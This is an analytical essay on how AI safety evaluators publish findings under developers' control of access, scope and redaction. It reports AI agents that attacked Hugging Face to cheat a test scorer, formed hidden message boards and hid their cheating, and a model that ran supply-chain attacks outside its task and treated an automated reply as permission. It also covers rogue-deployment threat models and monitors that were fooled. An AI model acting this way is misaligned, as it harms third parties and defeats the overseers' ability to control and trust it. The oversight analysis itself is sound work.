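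On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new model of this kind. Mint's summary adds that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

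Politico relied on unnamed sources, but a British official also confirmed its report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The official's claim that this had always been the policy is harder to accept, since AISI had tested Mythos in April and Astra before its release in September. The claim could still be true if American officials had reviewed those models first. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy.

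The American government had other reasons to restrict access. Earlier in 2026 it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which affected far more people than AISI's staff. These accounts include no claim that the August report influenced the request. The request also covered OpenAI, whose model took only 2 of the 19 actions. AISI's report may still have had an effect, because companies and officials don't always give their real reasons. But losing access after a critical report is only weak evidence that the report caused the loss, especially when a government was also restricting access for others.

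AISI kept publishing after Politico's report. Four days later, on 28 September, it released findings on GPT-6 Astra that were worse for OpenAI than those of August. This time the tests ran entirely in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval.

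OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra did better, receiving 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour while Sol received 73. AISI's report therefore showed the public that a model can behave better overall and worse in one dangerous kind of task, which a general average would have hidden.

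The restriction did not last long. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by the United States and cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for it. He would not promise that the access was permanent. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

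On the same day, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. AISI had said since 2023 that it was not a regulator, so this statement need not have been a concession made as part of a bargain.

The best evidence that AISI did not lose access to OpenAI's models by naming them is its testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, on which it published results on 1 December. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of the model before release. OpenAI had therefore given AISI another unreleased model after AISI criticised its models by name in August, September or both. AISI had also shown the new findings to the prime minister before publishing them.

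Those findings were serious. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI published many reasons for caution, including disabled safeguards, no human defenders and a network error that gave the models a better starting position than intended. But this finding was about capability, and capability findings imply less fault than any other kind.

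There is less evidence about Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the August incident. AISI published a further study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, but it already had the records of those runs, so it did not need a new model from the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's relationship with Anthropic has changed unless they know which of the company's models it has received since August.

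The episode also affects an evaluator's decision about whether to publish. In the earlier example, publishing a single finding did good worth 30 but put future access worth 42 at risk, so silence was better. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will cut off access regardless of what the evaluator publishes. Silence then protects access worth only 0.7 × 42 = 29.4, so the evaluator should publish. A foreign institute gains less from staying on good terms with a developer if the developer's government can end the arrangement anyway. This would change if American officials were more likely to block an institute that published bad news about American companies, and the events of 2026 are too few to show whether they are.

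### CAISI's reports on American and Chinese models

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first voluntary agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that the agreements were not legally binding and gave the institute access before and after release. By May 2026 both companies had updated agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has publicly named American models, as in the joint reports of late 2024. But OpenAI, rather than CAISI, told the public about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, in a post about how well the two had worked together.

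CAISI treated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, very differently. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models with "shortcomings and risks" in the title. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That finding counts against Kimi K3 only as a product, since weaker capability for cyber attacks is better for public safety.

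One possible explanation is that DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models with open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. CAISI doesn't need permission to test such a model, and it has less reason to report a weakness privately. OpenAI can repair ChatGPT Agent for all its users at once, but DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Those people need to hear about the weakness themselves. This justifies some of the difference in treatment.

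There is also direct evidence for another explanation, national interest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations where appropriate. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American industry, so the finding that American models are safer and more capable than Chinese ones may be accurate and still be the kind the department most wants to publish.

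CAISI may also have been freer to name DeepSeek and Moonshot because it had no known testing agreement with either, and so no access to lose if they objected. But an institute can name developers even when it has access to lose, because AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI while it depended on both for unreleased models.

All three explanations predict the same thing about DeepSeek and Kimi, so those reports can't show which matters most. An open-weight model from an American company would be a better test. CAISI could examine it without permission, and its users would have the same need for a public warning, but the national interest would weigh against publishing. CAISI has already tested an open-weight OpenAI model as a comparison in the DeepSeek report. A report on the weaknesses of such a model, as blunt as the one on DeepSeek, would be good evidence that CAISI applies the same rule to everyone.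 Without one, national interest looks like a large part of the explanation, particularly since CAISI was instructed to examine Chinese models.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

AISI's silence is most noticeable in disputes about what a company did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking a promise made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They argued that Google had released the model without proper details of its safety tests, which it published only weeks later. They also asked Google to name the government agencies and outside organisations that had tested each new model, and to say when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through safety checks, including by AISI.

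Google was therefore using AISI's name to defend itself. AISI's list of posts includes no evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and no response to the letter. In its next post about Google, in December 2025, AISI announced a closer research partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI may have raised the matter privately with Google or ministers, and it may have commented to the press, but it published no account of what it had tested.

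AISI had some good reasons to stay out of the argument. It doesn't enforce the Seoul commitments, and parliamentarians and a campaign group were asking it, in effect, to take sides against a company whose cooperation it needed. Its findings on the model may also have contained confidential or dangerous information. But it could have published the dates on which it received the model and finished testing. Those dates would have shown whether the checks that Google mentioned took place before or after the release, without revealing anything about the model's weaknesses. AISI could publish the same dates for every model it tests, so that no company could take them as an accusation.

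Parliament can ask for such information, but one Commons committee has had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September 2026 that the committee he chairs had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then offered a date when the committee's members would be away.

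## What independent evaluators have published with developers' consent

METR has published findings about how AI companies use and monitor their most advanced models internally. The companies have let METR reach its own conclusions but kept control over how much of their confidential evidence it can publish. In one investigation, OpenAI also set the dates that METR could examine.

### The Frontier Risk Report

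METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models.

The report considers whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

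METR needed access to reach the reassuring part of this conclusion, that companies could probably catch misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning. It thought so because the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. Its evidence included confidential details of how the models were built, and statements from the companies, which METR had to take on trust, that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Someone who tested only the public products would not have had either kind of evidence.

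METR explained in its posts announcing the report that it first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but it had no editorial control. It could therefore withhold evidence for a conclusion it disliked, but not remove the conclusion. This protects the evaluator's judgement but leaves readers with less evidence to check it against. Companies are also more likely to approve evidence that makes them look careful, so a harsh conclusion may appear with less support than a mild one.

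METR's summary of the findings mostly treats the four companies as a group. For example, it describes their monitoring systems as variable in quality without ranking them. Anthropic is an exception, because it let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks to test its monitors. The researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. As with AISI's reports on named models, the public learned most about the weaknesses of a company that was unusually open.

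A list of participants is harder to interpret if companies are allowed to leave an assessment without the public learning that they took part. Suppose six companies join, the evaluator finds serious problems at two, and one of them leaves after reading its private report. The public then sees five companies, one of which has a serious problem. Readers will think the rate was 20 per cent, when it was actually 33 per cent. They also can't tell whether a company missing from the list left, refused to join or was never invited.

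There is still a good argument for allowing silent exits. The companies with the most to hide might otherwise refuse to join, and the evaluator would learn nothing about them. A company that leaves has at least received a private report and may act on it. The evaluator could reduce the distortion by announcing how many companies left, but there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which ones. A better rule would let companies leave only before they see their results. Some would still leave because they already knew their weaknesses, but none could leave after seeing a bad report.

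The report's reassuring findings also applied only to the models of early 2026. According to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), the company disclosed in September that its new GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable". METR hopes to repeat its assessment periodically, which would cover newer models, but each company would have to consent again after seeing what METR published about it the first time.

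### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test.

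The researchers set out the terms of their work in unusual detail. They agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July, the day they first arrived.

| | What the researchers had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | A longer stay, as in METR's three weeks at Anthropic |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the records from 7 July onwards | Earlier misconduct by agents in training, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July |
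| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the agents did and why | How training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | |
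| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved | The unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |

The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI allowed neither for the main model. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones that METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, since many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer was also likely to put part of the blame on a test that other people had designed.

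The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models. That is small beside the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the previous six months, so METR needed OpenAI's technology rather than its money. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A rival company's model might have been a better reader, but OpenAI would probably not have wanted its confidential transcripts to go to a competitor.

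### Late data and changes to the text

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. That search was likely to miss agents that used the message board without joining the attack. In their first draft, the researchers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and in their second they noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each draft. On the third visit, in mid-August, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers already had some of these.

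This time the researchers checked how complete the data was. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had.

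Noting the gaps in a draft therefore seems to have worked as private pressure. If OpenAI had refused to supply more data, the public report would presumably have stated that the evidence was incomplete. But supplying data was easier than withdrawing a product or admitting to a false statement would have been, so this case does not show that the same pressure would work on a harder demand.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. In a redaction statement at the start of the report, the researchers confirm that OpenAI removed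 nothing else important to their conclusions.

A redaction statement covers only what the developer removed. Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't see what changed. Some of these changes may have made the report fairer or easier to read. But emphasis matters a great deal when journalists and members of Congress read only the first few pages.

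The authors admit that their own interests affected the text. They write in a footnote that METR's work, including both the Frontier Risk Report and the investigation, relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that what they wrote might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They still stand by their claims and conclusions.

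This is direct evidence that, as described earlier, the value of future access affects what an evaluator publishes now. Few organisations would admit this so plainly, but readers can't easily use the admission because they don't know which passages were affected. They might discount the whole report or ignore the footnote. A list of the main changes in emphasis would have been more useful, and it need not have revealed any of OpenAI's secrets.

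Little evidence suggests that the report deterred developers. In early October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents too. Developers may be willing to tolerate a frank report, or METR may have softened this one enough to keep them comfortable. It would take a harsher report to tell which explanation is right.

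### The dispute over independence

Critics objected more to OpenAI's control of the investigation than to anything the researchers had found. In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, supplied data on only one week and limited other access. He asked the company whether it had denied the researchers anything they requested. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost all the data came from one week.

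Blumenthal's best evidence came from a different group of researchers, who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. The agreement with METR did not cover whether OpenAI knew or why it did not tell the public.

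Wijk and colleagues disclosed this limitation. They said that the agents' earlier activity was out of scope, and that several people at OpenAI had described the models as prone to creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. A careful reader would have known that there was more to find. But the report did not explain how OpenAI had responded to the earlier incidents, and the redaction statement did not reveal this gap because it applied only to what the researchers had seen. The choice of dates and questions probably limited the public's knowledge more than any edit to the text.

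Common Dreams quoted a related argument from two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They objected to the lack of an alternative and wanted a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could work with outside experts such as METR.

The researchers defend their work by saying that OpenAI gave them unusual access and that the conclusions are their own. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and provided more data when they asked. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The evidence they published partly supports both sides. The researchers interpreted the records independently, even rejecting the first set of data as incomplete, but they had much less independence in choosing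 what to investigate. Their findings about the agents deserve a good deal of trust, but the report can't clear OpenAI of mishandling the incident because they did not examine that question.

People may treat an outside report as a substitute for a company's own records. This can reduce the pressure on the company to publish those records, even though the outside evaluators saw material that the public did not. When Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs, the company referred him to several public accounts of the incident, including the METR and Redwood assessment. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the reply insufficient and said OpenAI had still not released the logs.

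### What the outsiders added

It is difficult to tell which facts the public learned from the outside researchers and which from OpenAI. OpenAI released its own technical report in the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI had drawn on the outside investigation in writing it, so a fact that appears in both may have come from Wijk and colleagues. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI told the public more than the researchers did in some respects. It had already described the agents' earlier message boards, and the later break-in to its own systems, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

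The claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and not to steal secrets or do damage, would sound self-serving if it came only from OpenAI. It is more believable from researchers who read the transcripts and explained how their conclusions might be wrong. The researchers also revealed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had been too narrow for a reliable account, which a company has little reason to volunteer.

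Platformer wrote that many observers were shocked by the report's account of how far the agents had gone and how rarely they considered alerting a human. The report named OpenAI publicly, but the incident was already public, and Hugging Face, as a victim, had its own reasons to talk about it. OpenAI therefore gave up less by agreeing to the investigation than it would have if nobody outside the company had known about the incident.

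### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has a more regular arrangement with Anthropic, which writes reports on the risks from its own models. METR reviews the company's argument and publishes its opinion. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Some cover a whole report and others a single section, such as the risk that AI will automate research and development.

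In May 2026, METR published a review of that section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to help it judge the argument. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differed. The original assessed the report as METR first received it, and the update accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

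METR published both its original review and an updated one, and advised readers to rely on the original. Publishing both is a good way to handle criticism that a developer has already accepted, because it gives the company credit for the correction and keeps a record of what it first claimed. If METR had published only the updated review, Anthropic could have fixed the faults in its argument without anyone outside knowing they had existed. The investigators at OpenAI could not have published their original draft, which contained confidential quotations, but they could have described how the final version differed from it.

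In October 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models. It published details of its recommendations and of what OpenAI did in response. Under this arrangement, a developer that rejected a recommendation would have to do so in public.

These reviews are narrower than an investigation. Anthropic writes the argument, so it first chooses which risks to discuss and which evidence to use. METR can object to an omission only if it knows or suspects that the missing evidence exists. An advantage of the reviews is that they are regular, so outsiders would notice if Anthropic stopped inviting METR to review its reports, whereas they would not notice if a company quietly declined a one-off assessment.

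METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access to their models and credits for using them. Anthropic is therefore not paying METR for a favourable opinion, but METR would lose access to the company's internal evidence if Anthropic ended the arrangement. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host will have more such access to lose.

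### Testimony to the Senate

An evaluator can also testify before a legislature without any developer approving the text. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the official page for a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, lists METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as witnesses. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said he had also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

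Because of the August investigation, senators asking about events at OpenAI could question someone whose organisation had examined the records, instead of having to rely on the company's published account. Painter described the agents' message board, the attack and the agents' attempts to hide their cheating. Hobbhahn also named OpenAI when he told senators that one of its models had reasoned partly in language that people could not fully understand.

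In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about models' abilities, how well safeguards work and incidents of unwanted behaviour. Several senators supported him. Private engagement with one developer would have been a poor way to seek this, because he wanted a change in what every company discloses.

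An evaluator that testifies is still bound by its promises of confidentiality. Painter's main figures on the Hugging Face incident had already appeared in the August report, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. The hearing gave him a more powerful audience and let him add his own recommendations, but it did not reveal what OpenAI had removed. An evaluator also can't call a hearing when it has an urgent warning. Painter spoke more than two months after the attack, at a hearing senators had called because the incident was already well known.

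METR has not obviously lost its access to OpenAI by testifying. On 22 October, about three weeks after the hearing, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. OpenAI may have agreed to that test before Painter testified, so whether it invites METR back for another will be better evidence.

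## Contract terms that decide who controls publication

Before any testing begins, an evaluator's contract can determine what the public will learn. METR and Redwood reached their own conclusions about the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and which confidential facts they could publish. In autumn 2026, several evaluators preparing to work inside AI companies for weeks or months tried to negotiate better terms.

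### From pledges to negotiations

On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to host embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. Reuters reported that Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control" and that OpenAI agreed days later they should have "editorial independence". Altman also promised them "employee-like access".

These phrases left much unspecified. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no editorial control either, but they still decided which confidential evidence METR could publish. Access "like" an employee's could mean a senior engineer's ability to search most of the company's code and messages, or a temporary worker's access to a single folder.

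Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. They want independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI published its own list of seven principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle would give developers time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it.

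Anthropic and OpenAI were less willing in private than in public to let evaluators publish freely. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

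Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what they said. Anthropic wanted a right to approve the whole report, although a right to redact secrets would address its understandable worry that newcomers might not keep them.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, before the two had settled what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. One objection to the choice is that Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the developers whose products its clients use. A harsh report from Faculty could cost Accenture more money than the evaluation brings in. But a large consulting company can survive without Anthropic's goodwill more easily than a small laboratory that only tests models. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner,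 told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty could help people decide whether to trust its reports by publishing its contract and a list of any business between Accenture and Anthropic.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. An evaluator inside a company may see a training method that took years to develop and could reveal it in a published report. Reuters' sources said that both companies feared embedded staff would take such knowledge to rivals. Every extra person with access to internal systems also gives hackers another way in, and a precise account of a broken safeguard may help criminals as well as customers.

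Confidentiality can also make employees more candid with evaluators, because they don't expect to see their words in a newspaper. A casual remark may be wrong, or true of only one team, so it is fair to let the company check it.

Other reasons deserve less sympathy. The companies may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations, and a bad report could lower the price. They also have to think about lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its embedded evaluators.

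The same fact may be both a company secret and safety information, so a contract can't simply protect one and release the other. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model learned to deceive people. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

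OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining their internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots and includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The blogger thezvi quotes much of OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, and Transluce details its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

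| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people spend four months testing whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them | OpenAI must agree to the questions, models and periods, selects the employees Apollo can interview, and can redact evidence |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers a single run. A broader test of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
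| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Uses its tools to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

All of this is still less access than an employee has, and Transluce said so in its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected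 to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms support the criticism. Different tasks need different access, but no difference in task explains why Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal models.

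Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argued that outside testing was not meaningful without access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less access. It may have judged that it would learn more from four months of partial access than from refusing, and that it could ask for more once inside.

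thezvi points out another gap, which is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements therefore cover what models do and how well OpenAI tests them, but largely leave out the company's own conduct. The nearest exception is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027, which would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

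### Scope

As in the Hugging Face investigation, a narrow scope can hide more than redactions do.

Apollo plans to assess four claims about subversion, its term for a model working against its own safeguards or those of its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide the relevant code, data and training records, but only for agreed claims, models and periods.

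The two sides soon disagreed about what that meant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". With access that narrow, Apollo could say something about the first claim, but only for that part of that model's training, and very little about the other three. Apollo could truthfully report that it saw no subversion, but this could easily mislead people who remembered the November announcement.

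METR has more freedom within its scope, as it can set its own priorities and devise its own experiments on the training run it examines. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to something smaller, though the largest run is a sensible place to start.

Transluce has the best answer to the problem. It can request more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This makes refusals public without exposing any secret. The METR and Redwood report on Hugging Face would have been easier to judge with such a list. But the list will miss any records that Transluce doesn't know to ask for.

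### Approval and redaction

A right to approve the text gives the developer the most control, because the developer can block a report without giving a reason. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's earlier contracts, one of which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing any research from the work. The confidential information covered the answers of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract, so evaluators also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the approval requirement.

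In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not apply to results from the version of a model that OpenAI has released to the public. Under these terms, the evaluator in the opening example could not have reported, without approval, that it got past the filters on the unreleased model. After the release, it could have repeated the attack on the public version and published the result. But it probably could not have said that it had warned the developer weeks earlier, and without that fact the finding would concern only the model, not the company's conduct.

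OpenAI said in 2025 that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. An accuracy review is useful because evaluators make mistakes, but the company can correct those mistakes by sending comments and doesn't need a veto. OpenAI told Reuters that it no longer seeks to approve whole reports, which is an improvement if its contracts match that statement.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists several other arrangements in a questionnaire for AI companies, from letting evaluators publish freely after a model's release to having the company publish the report itself. Under one arrangement, the company promises, before seeing the results, to include the evaluator's unredacted report in the document it publishes with the model. The company then can't back out if the results are bad, though it may insist on a narrower assessment in return.

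A right to redact restricts an evaluator less than a veto does. Apollo keeps its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. This rule is worth having but would be hard to enforce, because almost everything an evaluator sees inside a developer is confidential. A company that dislikes a finding will usually have an acceptable reason to remove the evidence for it.

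Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions therefore gives it more protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Apollo can also describe the other limits on its work. An early example is Meinke's complaint about scope, a limit the public might otherwise never have heard about.

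In late 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with a redaction statement that was less reassuring than the one on Hugging Face. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

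Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, which is strong evidence that METR controlled that conclusion. But whether progress will keep accelerating depends largely on the bottlenecks, and outsiders can't check that part of the argument. The redaction statement shows them exactly where they have to trust METR, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a developer willing to accept such a statement can keep redacting.

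### What employees say

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

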